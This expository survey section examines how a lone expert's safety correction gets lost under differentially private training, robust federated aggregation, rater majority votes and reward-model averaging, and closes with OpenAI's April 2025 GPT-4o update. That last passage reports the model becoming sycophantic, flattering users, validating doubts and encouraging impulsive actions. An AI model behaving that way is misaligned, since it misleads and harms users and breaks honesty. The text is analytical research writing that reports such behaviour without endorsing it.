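Few studies measure the effect of one record under private training, but many compare small groups of examples with large ones. Feldman's theory predicts that small groups should lose more accuracy. In one of his calculations, the data contain 5,000 kinds of case with Zipf frequencies and ten possible labels, and the privacy limit corresponds to an ε of about 1.8. The limit raises the error rate by about 1.5 percentage points with 50,000 examples and by about 3.5 points with 10,000. If one dataset combines two such groups, the same limit raises the smaller group's error rate by more than twice as much.

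#### Early experiments

In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's 2019 experiment with a rare digit 8, clipping alone and noise alone each left accuracy on the 8s at 93%, but together they cut it to 77%. Accuracy on the well-represented digit 2 stayed at 98%. Without clipping, the gradients for the 8s were large enough to overcome the noise. After clipping to size 1, they were about as large as the noise. With only 50 images of the 8 instead of 500, the private model did not learn the digit at any privacy budget below 10.

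To bound the whole error in a group's average gradient, Xu and colleagues add a term for the noise to their clipping bias:

noise term = C / (number of the group's examples in the batch × ε)

The whole batch shares the same noise, so a group with few examples contributes little signal relative to that noise. For a group of one in a batch of 250, the noise per example is 250 times as large as for the whole batch.

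They also repeated the digit experiment with a similar privacy budget and a lower learning rate. Accuracy on the 8s fell from 92.9% without privacy to 24.9% with it, a drop of 68 points compared with 20 in the earlier experiment. The harm to a small group therefore depends heavily on the training settings as well as on ε.

In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) studied hospital records, where rare cases are often important. They trained models to predict which of about 22,000 intensive-care patients would die. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best ordinary model scored 0.82, and a private version with an ε of 3.5 scored 0.60. The score fell less for predicting long hospital stays, which were much more common than deaths, from 0.69 to 0.60.

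The researchers then used influence functions to estimate which training patients had helped the predictions. In the ordinary model, the patients who had died were the most helpful group, even though they were a small minority. Under strict privacy, their average influence fell from 2.28 to 0.04, and the survivors became the most helpful group. Standard fairness measures, which compare a model's performance across ethnic groups, showed almost no change because predictions had become poor for everyone. A developer who checked only those measures would have missed the rare cases' loss of influence.

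#### Two theories from 2026

Two recent papers analyse why private training hurts unusual examples, using small two-layer networks that are simple enough for proofs. In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) bound the loss on each group of examples. The part of the bound that comes from privacy is proportional to:

1 / (group's share of the data × fraction of the gradient that survives clipping × feature-to-noise ratio)

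The feature-to-noise ratio is the strength of the pattern that identifies the group, divided by the size of the noise. If a group becomes ten times rarer, the privacy term becomes ten times larger. A model can still do well on an unusual pattern if the pattern is strong, and it can do badly on a common group whose pattern is weak. More training does not remove the privacy term, because with a fixed privacy budget, each extra step requires more noise in all the others.

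Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, start from the idea that a model can classify an image correctly either by learning a feature that the whole class shares or by memorizing finer details that occur in a few images. Unusual images often lack the shared feature, so the model depends on the details. In their theory, clipping and noise weaken both kinds of learning, but the error bound grows faster for unusual images. Adding more unusual images helps an ordinary model but can stop helping a private one.

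Comparing two upper bounds cannot prove that one error is larger than the other, so experiments are needed to test for a difference. On two standard image datasets, ordinary models were about equally accurate on typical and unusual images, while private models at ε = 8 were clearly less accurate on the unusual ones.

Both theories assume that the batch size grows in proportion to the dataset. Language models aren't trained this way, and the theories cover only two-layer networks, so we can't use their formulas to calculate a refusal rate for the running example. They do suggest that a rare correction survives better if it has a strong, distinctive pattern, which a family of dangerous requests lacks if it closely resembles harmless ones.

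#### Evidence against a general penalty

A larger group can lose more accuracy than a smaller one. In the census data that Xu and colleagues studied, men had larger gradients and lost more accuracy than women, even where men were the majority. A large group can have large gradients if its cases are hard to predict.

Better training methods can also remove most of the overall loss in performance. Berrada and colleagues took image models pretrained extensively on public photographs and fine-tuned them privately on chest X-rays. On one dataset of 224,000 X-rays, the ranking score was 0.900 without privacy, 0.892 at ε = 8 and 0.863 at ε = 1. They found no systematic increase in the differences between patient groups defined by age, sex and race, although results for the smallest groups varied more.

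Suriyakumar and colleagues had done much worse on another chest X-ray dataset, where their score fell from 0.84 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. Their model had also been pretrained on ordinary photographs, so pretraining alone cannot explain the difference. They got only 0.51 even with so little noise that ε was about 174,000, which gives no practical privacy. The failure must therefore have come largely from the training method. Berrada and colleagues attribute their success to several changes, above all removing batch normalization (a component that mixes information between examples) and using much larger batches.

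Pretraining may help less when the private data look very different from the pretraining data. Xu and Chen prove, for the small networks they study, that the benefit shrinks as the useful features in the two datasets diverge. In the X-ray experiments, the features carried over well enough even though X-rays look very different from photographs.

None of this removes the limit on what a model can learn from a single record. A private model can be very accurate on a large group of patients while learning almost nothing from any one of them. Pretraining can, however, change the starting point. If a model already refused 30% of the dangerous requests, one comparison could raise the rate to about 90% under a privacy budget of 2. At a starting rate of 1%, the same comparison cannot raise it above 7.4%. The expert is most likely to flag a family of requests like this second one, which the model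 almost never refuses.

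## Robust aggregation of updates

Robust aggregation replaces the average, rather than changing what goes into it as clipping and noise do. Researchers developed it mostly for federated learning, in which many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train one model without sharing their data. At each step, a server sends out the current model, each participant calculates an update (usually a gradient) from its own data, and the server combines the updates.

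The server cannot see the participants' data, and some participants may be faulty or hostile. If the server averages the updates, a single bad participant can make the result arbitrarily wrong, as *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) assumes that these participants, called Byzantine, know everything about the system and can send anything. Its method works as long as slightly fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine.

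### Four robust rules

Suppose 100 participants each send one number. Ninety-nine send 0 and one sends 10, so the average is 0.1. Four common rules handle this as follows, where n is the number of participants and f is the number that the developer thinks may be faulty, here 1:

- The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately and uses the middle value of the updates. The result is 0.
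- The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. It drops the 10 and one of the 0s, and the result is 0.
- The geometric median treats each update as a point in space and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For single numbers this is the ordinary median, so the result is again 0.
- Krum selects one participant's update. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, here 97, and selects the update with the lowest score. Each 0 scores 0 and the 10 scores 97 × 10² = 9,700, so Krum selects a 0.

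If the outlier were a million instead of 10, the average would be 10,000, but all four rules would still give 0.

Real updates are never identical. If the other 99 followed a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the outlier would move the average by 0.1, the trimmed mean by about 0.026 and the median by about 0.013, according to a calculation made for this reference. A larger outlier would move the average further, but not the trimmed mean or the median.

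### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an aggregation rule is the smallest share of outliers that can make the rule fail. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a breakdown point of 50% for the median, which is the highest any rule can reach without more knowledge about the data. If half of the participants send 0 and half send 10, there is no way to tell from the numbers alone which half is honest.

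A high breakdown point stops outliers from moving the result arbitrarily far, but the result can still be some distance from the average of the honest updates. The two are close only if honest updates resemble each other. In *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) describe the usual assumption that Byzantine updates differ more from honest ones than honest ones do from each other.

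### When honest participants have different data

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give a simple example of how this assumption can fail. If 51 honest participants hold −1 and 50 hold +1, the average is about −0.01, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return −1, as they would without the other 50 participants.

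They found the same problem when they trained a model on handwritten digits with 20 participants and no attackers. Each digit had only a fraction as many images as the one before it. Participants had similar mixes of digits in one version and different mixes in the other. The last column of the table shows the results with a repair called bucketing, explained below.

| Rule | Similar data | Different data | Different data, with bucketing |
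|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The models with less than 90% accuracy had learned only the two or three most common digits. Neither plain averaging nor centered clipping lost accuracy. Centered clipping starts from a guess at the average and limits how far each update can be from it, much as per-example clipping limits the size of each gradient.

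Attackers can exploit these differences by copying one honest participant, which gives that participant's data too much weight. When 5 of 25 participants did this, accuracy was 92.7% with averaging, 64.3% with the coordinate-wise median and 37.3% with Krum. No rule can filter out the copies, because each is identical to an honest update. In *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, Yang, Shi and Li (2025) find a trade-off between a rule's robustness and its accuracy when nobody is attacking.

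### Why a truthful minority looks like an attack

Suppose the server allows for one dishonest participant among 100 and receives ninety-nine updates of 0 and one of 10. If the 10 is false, the average of the honest updates is 0. If one of the 0s is false instead, the average is 10/99, or about 0.1. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so any rule based only on the updates must give the same answer.

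Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, define robustness in a way that settles which answer it has to be. For every group of n − f updates that could be the honest ones, a robust rule must satisfy:

(distance from result to group average)² ≤ κ × average squared distance of the group's updates from their own average

A smaller κ (kappa) means a more accurate rule. If the honest group is the ninety-nine 0s, the right-hand side is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0 and the truthful dissenter has no influence. The same argument applies to any group of up to f dissenters. If the server allows for ten liars, ten honest experts who all send 10 also have no influence.

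When the dissenters are honest, this answer is wrong, and the size of its error sets a lower limit on κ. Allouah and colleagues prove that no rule can have a κ below f / (n − 2f). With up to ten liars among 100 participants, this limit is 0.125, so the worst-case error is at least 35% (√0.125) of the typical spread of honest updates.

#### What the theorems cover

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a similar limit for the whole of training. For any training algorithm, some sets of participants lead to a final error at least proportional to δ × ζ², where δ is the share of dishonest participants and ζ² measures how much honest gradients differ. Longer training does not remove this error. In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) calculate how much error must remain and how fast the rest can shrink,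 and they design methods that nearly match these limits.

These results assume that dishonest participants are a minority, that the loss is smooth, and that there are limits on both the random noise in honest participants' gradients and how much those participants differ from one another. They are worst-case results, so they do not mean that every honest minority loses its influence.

Karimireddy and colleagues also describe a way around the limit. If a model is large enough to fit everyone's data at once, honest gradients all shrink towards zero and become more alike, which makes attackers easier to spot. Their proof requires that:

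average squared difference between honest gradients ≤ B² × (size of their average)², with B² < 1 / (60cδ)

Here c is a constant that depends on the rule. The condition fails when a single honest gradient differs from the rest. If 99 of 100 honest gradients have reached 0 and one is still 10, B² must be at least 99, but the theorem requires B² to be below 1.7 when 1% of participants are dishonest and c = 1.

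### Repairs for differing data

Bucketing randomly divides the participants into small buckets, averages the updates in each bucket and applies a robust rule to the averages. These averages resemble each other more than the original updates do, which is why bucketing raised accuracy in the digit experiment. But one dishonest participant can contaminate its bucket's average. As Wang, Sheng and colleagues point out, buckets of two can lower a rule's breakdown point from 50% to 25%. Bucketing also doesn't help a lone participant whose update differs from the rest, because its bucket's average is still an outlier among the 50.

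Allouah and colleagues propose nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself, before applying a robust rule. Here n is the number of participants and f is the number the server assumes may be dishonest. With n = 100 and f = 10, each average covers 90 updates. If ten participants send 10 and the other ninety send 0, the ninety have only one another as nearest neighbours, so their averages stay at 0. If twenty send 10, only eighty 0s are left, so every average includes at least ten of the 10s. A dissenting minority therefore affects the other participants' averages only when it has more than f members.

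The table shows this threshold for several rules, again with n = 100 and f = 10. The figures were calculated for this reference.

| Rule | 1 sends 10 | 10 send 10 | 20 send 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Median, geometric median or Krum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Median after bucketing in pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median after nearest-neighbour mixing | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
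| Centered clipping (guess 0, maximum pull 1) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Centered clipping is the only robust rule here that leaves a lone dissenter any influence. It can do so because it doesn't meet the strict definition of robustness when its guess and maximum pull are fixed in advance, as they are in this example. Wang, Sheng and colleagues object that clipped outliers still bias the result, and that the bias grows with the share of outliers and with the differences between honest participants. Their own rule ignores any update beyond a cutoff, which is about three times the typical spread of honest updates if 10% of participants may be Byzantine. On handwritten digits with 5 of 20 participants hostile, its worst accuracy across six attacks was 95.0%, compared with 9.8% for a rule they prove equivalent to centered clipping. But under their rule an expert whose update falls beyond the cutoff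 has no influence, whereas clipping would have left a little.

Another repair is for each participant to send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum, instead of its latest gradient. This smooths out random noise between batches, making it harder for an attacker to hide in that noise. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the differences between participants' data remain. With less noise, a lone participant whose updates differ from the rest may stand out even more.

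Erbani and colleagues deal with participants that have different proportions of the same labels, such as hospitals that specialize in different diseases. Each participant reweights its examples to compute its gradient as if everyone had the same mix of labels. This brings honest updates closer together when the hospitals have seen the same diseases in different proportions, but it can't correct for a disease that only one hospital has seen.

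### Fairness and robustness

In federated learning, this problem appears as a conflict between robustness and fairness, which here means that the model also works well for participants with unusual data. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that classical robust methods may filter out honest participants with rare data, particularly those from minority groups.

The experiment closest to the expert's situation comes from *Attack of the Tails* (2020), which trained an image classifier with 200 participants, ten per round. An attacker and ten honest participants received photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the original dataset lacked. Krum never selected an update from any of these ten honest participants. Multi-Krum, which accepts several updates per round, occasionally did, but only when several of them appeared in the same round.

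As with single examples, a participant's high loss can mean either rare data or wrong labels. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *FedPCA* that the losses of participants with rare data and those with wrong labels can overlap completely. Giving high-loss participants more weight therefore amplifies wrong labels, while giving them less weight neglects rare data. Wu and colleagues also measure how clearly the model's internal features separate a participant's examples into groups, which requires no labels. When the loss is high, the labels are probably wrong if the features separate well, and the data are probably rare if they separate poorly.

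This test could easily misclassify an expert's correction. The model may represent the dangerous request clearly and still confidently prefer the answer the expert rejected, a pattern the method associates with wrong labels.

In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how many honest participants different filters reject. Training gave more weight to participants with high losses, so their updates were larger. A filter based on size rejected 22–36% of honest updates from the fifth of participants with the highest losses and caught only 61–69% of hostile ones. The FUSE filter uses 20 trusted examples of each known class to check whether an update could be a mixture of gradients from those classes. It rejected at most 10% of the high-loss honest updates and caught 86–99.8% of hostile ones. The trusted examples must cover what honest participants know, so the filter might reject a correction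 about a danger that the examples don't include.

Overestimating the number of hostile participants can also make the filter remove more of the honest participants' influence. When the server still allowed for four hostile participants although there were none, accuracy hardly changed, but the share of honest participants' weighted influence that passed the filter fell to 61% in the worst case, from 84% when there really were four.

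Wrongly rejecting a participant can also affect later training. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that participants mistaken for attackers may lose payments and future work, and may stop taking part. An expert mistaken for an attacker might not report the next problem.

### Training on one central dataset

This evidence comes from federated learning, mostly with small image classifiers, and no experiment taught a language model a safety correction. The developer in the running example has all 100,000 comparisons, calculates the gradients and normally averages them. Robust aggregation can therefore reduce the influence of the expert's comparison only if the developer adds it to training. Averaging can also work against a participant, because a step that points against their update tends to raise their loss, as *CRAFT* (2026) explains.

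A central developer also has less need for robust rules, because people who contribute data can submit bad examples but can't send arbitrary gradients. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied participants who have false labels but otherwise follow the training procedure. They proved that when honest participants' data differ enough from one another, averaging has a better error bound than leading robust rules. This result covers only false labels, so it may not apply to attackers who write their own prompts and answers.

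How much of the correction survives a robust rule depends on what the developer applies it to:

- **Machines.** A developer who splits training across several machines can shuffle the data so that each machine has a similar mix. Allouah and colleagues consider the assumption of similar data justifiable in a centralized setting. Each machine averages the correction with its other examples before the robust rule applies, so most of its effect probably survives. But shuffling spreads malicious examples too, so this mainly protects against faulty machines.
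- **Single examples.** Karimireddy and colleagues note that robust rules can fail even on similar data when each update comes from one example. In a batch of 250, the median would be close to zero for any parameter that only the correction needs to change. These are the parameters for which Adam could otherwise have made up for clipping.
- **Contributors.** If the developer combines each person's comparisons into one update, the federated results carry over most directly. The expert becomes one participant among many, and a correction may need support from more people than the developer has allowed for liars.

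The limit on telling honest minorities from liars applies only when the server has nothing but the updates. In federated learning, privacy restricts how far anyone can inspect the data, as *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes. A central developer can read the expert's comparison, test the model on the request and ask someone else to check the label. The developer has to make these checks before any step that merges judgments automatically. If several raters label the same answer as safe or unsafe, the median of their labels is the majority vote, and one expert cannot change it when the others agree.

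## Combining the judgments of many raters

A majority vote among raters can cancel out a lone expert's influence before training starts, just as a median of gradients can during training. In the running example, the expert's comparison went into the dataset unchanged. Many developers instead ask several people to judge each item and merge their answers into one label. They may then fit a reward model to the labels, combine its scores with other reward signals, and decide whether the trained model is good enough to release. The expert's judgment can get lost at each of these stages.

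### Majority votes and any-flag rules

Suppose that 1 rater in 20 can recognize a certain danger, and that three randomly chosen raters judge each item. A majority rule marks an item as dangerous if at least two of them flag it, which happens with probability:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

An any-flag rule sends the item to a reviewer if even one rater flags it:

1 − 0.95³ = 14%

The any-flag rule catches about 20 times as many dangerous items, but it also sends more harmless items to review. If each of three raters wrongly flags 2% of harmless items, about 6% of them (1 − 0.98³) go to review. The table, calculated for this reference, gives the figures for other numbers of raters. It assumes that raters judge independently and that those who can't recognize the danger never flag it by accident.

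| Raters per item | Danger caught by majority | Danger caught by any flag | Harmless items flagged by majority | Harmless items flagged by anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 14% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 23% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 37% | Almost none | 17% |

Hiring more raters makes the majority rule worse at catching this danger, because most of the new raters can't recognize it either.

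The any-flag figures are optimistic, since the reviewer still has to agree with the flag. A reviewer from the same pool, given no explanation, would recognize the danger only 5% of the time. The rule would then catch 5% of the 14% of dangerous items that are flagged, or 0.7% of all dangerous items, which is no better than the majority vote. It would also send many harmless items to review. In a dataset of 100,000 items with 100 dangerous ones, three raters per item would flag about 14 dangerous items and 5,900 harmless ones.

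Outvoting an expert's correction can also do harm. If the expert is one of the three raters and the other two prefer the detailed, dangerous answer, the merged label marks that answer as the better one. Training then teaches the model the opposite of what the expert recorded.

### Why developers use votes

Individual raters are often wrong, so their judgments are commonly combined by majority vote. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual set of safety tests, had ten people judge whether each model response in a deliberately difficult sample broke a stated rule. Individual raters matched the dataset's label 72.6% of the time, and the majority matched it 82.7% of the time. A language model had produced the labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not necessarily accuracy. If the raters' mistakes had been independent, the majority would have matched the label about 89% of the time,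 which suggests that the raters shared some of their mistakes.

Voting helps when each rater is right more than half the time. If 80% of raters recognize a danger, a majority vote of three raters catches it 90% of the time. A developer who knows only the raters' average skill can't tell whether 80% of raters or only 5% would recognize a particular danger.

*DisaBench* (2026) tests language models for harms to disabled people. When raters disagreed about whether a response was harmful, a further rater judged 57 of the disputed cases harmful and 86 safe. Counting these cases raised the overall rate of harmful responses from 17.5% to 23.6%. If the final rater was right, treating every disputed response as safe would have mislabeled 57 of them, and treating every one as harmful would have mislabeled 86.

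Voting can't remove a mistake that most raters share. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six AI reviewers judged whether content was safe. When they heard nothing from other reviewers, their majority vote produced fewer false alarms than the average reviewer did. When all six saw the same message with a wrong label, the average reviewer's false-alarm rate rose to 87.5% and the majority's to 100%. Raters who can see each other's flags could make the same mistake, so a flag is more informative if the other raters haven't seen it.

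### What happens to a disagreement

Projects often have a senior person settle disagreements, but a concern raised by only one rater may never reach that person. In one stage of *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, three workers labeled each item. The majority decided two-to-one splits, and a senior researcher saw an item only if all three workers chose different labels, which happened in 4.2% of cases. *MENTOR* (2025), which looks for hidden risks in specialist fields, also let the majority decide, but its three domain experts had to write down their reasons. A later reviewer can use such notes to understand a danger that the other raters missed.

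Raters' doubt can also go unrecorded when they agree on a single label. The two annotators in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) discussed ambiguous cases and labeled them non-harmful, which they considered the more conservative choice. Someone training on those labels could not tell a doubtful case from a clearly harmless one.

*Aegis2.0* (2025) uses both kinds of rule. Three language models judge each response, and a majority decides whether it is unsafe, but the label includes every category of harm that any of them named. One judge alone can therefore add a category to an unsafe response but can't make the response count as unsafe.

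A more refined method gives better raters more weight. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes Dawid and Skene's classic 1979 version. Their method estimates how often each rater gives each label for each possible correct label, then weights the votes accordingly. The survey notes that majority voting is often hard to outperform.

Even this method can overrule an expert. Suppose that 1% of items are dangerous, that ordinary raters notice 70% of all dangers and the expert notices 95%, and that each rater wrongly flags 2% of harmless items. If the expert flags an item and two ordinary raters don't, the probability that it is dangerous is only about 4%, so the merged label is "safe". But suppose ordinary raters notice this particular kind of danger only 5% of the time. Using that rate in the calculation would raise the probability to 31%. The classic method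 can't make that adjustment, because it estimates one skill level per rater and label for all topics.

#### Whether dissent is error

Much research on rater disagreement concerns offensive language, where people differ more in values than in technical knowledge. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found that majority labels for disgust agreed very poorly with 27 of 82 raters. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of the field, argues that treating disagreement as noise silences minority views.

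*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) checked whether dissenting raters had misread the text, using a hate-speech dataset in which raters had highlighted the words that led to their decision. When two raters labeled the same borderline post differently, they had highlighted substantially overlapping words 73.1% of the time. Most had therefore noticed the same evidence but applied different thresholds. An expert on a dangerous capability may instead disagree with other raters because of a detail whose significance they miss, so low overlap would not show that the expert was wrong.

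*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) models each group of raters as a set of rules, such as "unsafe if the text contains both of these features". Most demographic groups had rules that flagged conversations the majority had called safe. The researchers propose adding those rules to the majority's model. The added rules can only mark more text as unsafe, so they accumulate false alarms just as an any-flag rule does. For example, one rule that set college-educated raters apart flagged an answer suggesting tea for a cough.

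### Expert labels and their limits

One solution would be to have only experts label safety data, but they may not be able to label enough of it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, calls experts essential for safety-critical evaluation but says that crowdsourcing is often the only feasible way to collect enough comparisons for a reward model. If the work is divided this way, experts mostly judge finished models and supply little of the training data.

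The word "expert" also covers people with very different knowledge. *MetaHarm* (2025), a dataset of 19,422 possibly harmful videos, used ten trained students of communication and digital media as its experts. They might be good at applying a definition of harm, but their training would not help them recognize a dangerous laboratory technique.

Experts disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers about mental health on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between the answers. They disagreed more about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations than about answers on attention disorders.

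Much of this disagreement was consistent. One psychiatrist gave a high mark for professional boundaries only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI, and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Another accepted an answer that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Averaging these two ratings gives a 3, which matches neither standard. Jafari and colleagues recommend sending such disagreements to human reviewers. Three psychiatrists are a small sample, but the result suggests that an expert's flag may reflect one school of practice rather than a fact that other raters missed.

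Pairwise comparisons lose further information because they record which answer the expert preferred but not why. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians had also rated both answers for safety. In 46% of them, the clinician rated the preferred answer no more harmless than the rejected one. Most of these were ties, which may only mean that both answers were equally safe. The clinician preferred the less harmless answer in 4% of comparisons. Still, length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than their own ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did.

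Elhassan and colleagues repair the data by reversing a comparison when the same clinician rated the rejected answer as more harmless or more accurate. A developer can do this only if it has collected separate safety ratings. In the running example, a note of how dangerous the rejected answer is would distinguish the expert's comparison from thousands of comparisons about style.

### How a reward model averages over raters

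A developer can avoid voting by keeping every rater's comparison, but a standard reward model then does its own averaging. It sees the prompt and the two answers, not who compared them. If many raters compare the same two answers, the scores that best fit their choices satisfy:

σ(score of refusal − score of dangerous help) = share of raters who prefer the refusal

If only 1 rater in 20 recognizes the danger and prefers the refusal, the share is 0.05 and the refusal scores 2.9 points lower. More ratings from the same pool would only make that estimate more precise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review, warns that reinforcement learning can then amplify biases in the preference data, so a 95-to-5 split among raters could produce a model that almost never refuses.

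Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input hidden context. A rater's expertise is one example. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count:

Borda count of an answer = average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer

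The Borda count ignores how much better or worse one answer is than another. Suppose that 95% of raters consider a dangerous answer 1 point better than a refusal, while the 5% who understand it consider it 1,000 points worse. The dangerous answer wins 95% of the comparisons, even though raters on average consider it about 49 points worse than the refusal (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000 ≈ −49).

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The harm to low-income students is much greater than the benefit to the majority, who save a little time. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover average opinions from comparisons alone, since someone who finds an answer slightly worse and someone who finds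 it catastrophic make the same choice. They add that giving extra influence to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous, and that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

#### Keeping the disagreement

Their partial remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In one version, each answer has an average score μ and a spread s, and the fitted probability of a choice is:

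Pr(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Answers that raters disagree about get a wide range of scores. The developer can then train the main model on the low end of each range, which penalizes answers that some raters consider terrible.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The training data didn't label which standard applied to each comparison. They measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training. The last two rows of the table are for a version of the reward model that assigns a probability to each of several possible scores.

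| Reward model | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, with a single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, with a range, using the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the low end of the range roughly halved the rate compared with a standard reward model and lowered accuracy by two points. But half the data concerned harmlessness, and the experiment did not test whether one expert's comparison among 100,000 would widen the range enough to matter.

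In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models so that the share of models that prefer an answer matches the share of raters who do. Training with each reward model produces a different main model. This preserves minority preferences, but it works poorly for safety corrections. If 5% of raters recognize the danger and the developer picks one of the main models at random for each request, users get a refusal about 5% of the time, far below the 90% target in the running example.

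Other researchers change which judgments the developer collects. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider the case where AI simulations of people label most comparisons. Because the simulations imitate some people badly, the method requests a limited amount of human feedback where it expects the greatest overall benefit, taking into account the current quality of each person's labels. This improved predictions of people's preferences in role-playing conversations. A similar method might direct more questions to an expert whose judgments a simulation gets wrong, though someone would first have to notice the errors.

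The choice of answers shown to raters also matters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that standard ways of collecting comparisons cannot teach a model certain preferences. For example, if both answers in a pair give dangerous help, the comparison contains no refusal for the model to learn, whichever answer the expert picks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A correction can also disappear when the developer combines several rewards. Suppose the total is:

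total reward = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × reward from user ratings

If the primary reward is 1 point higher for a refusal and the user ratings are 3 points higher for a helpful answer, training favours the helpful answer once w, the weight on user ratings, exceeds 25%. This can happen even if the primary reward model has learned the safety correction perfectly.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a change in the balance between rewards contributed to a failed update of GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

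The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

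Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch checks did not test for sycophancy. Its expert testers had not explicitly flagged it either, but some worried about changes in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the positive results, and it launched the update.

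The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account a few days later, it called the launch decision "the wrong call".

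According to a later report in The Decoder, a technology news site, the team responsible for the model's tone gave a clearer warning, specifically calling the new version sycophantic. Management reportedly released it anyway because users in the trials came back more often. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, published soon after the rollback, Lambert (2025) doubted that OpenAI had chased engagement on purpose. He thought researchers naturally trust measurements over gut feelings, and that the reward from thumbs ratings had probably been too easy to exploit.

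In both accounts, favourable averages outweighed the doubts of a few expert testers in a decision about whether to release a model. This is not evidence that gradient clipping or any similar limit kept the model from learning a correction, because neither account mentions anyone turning the testers' doubts into training examples, and the weakening that OpenAI describes affected a whole reward signal.

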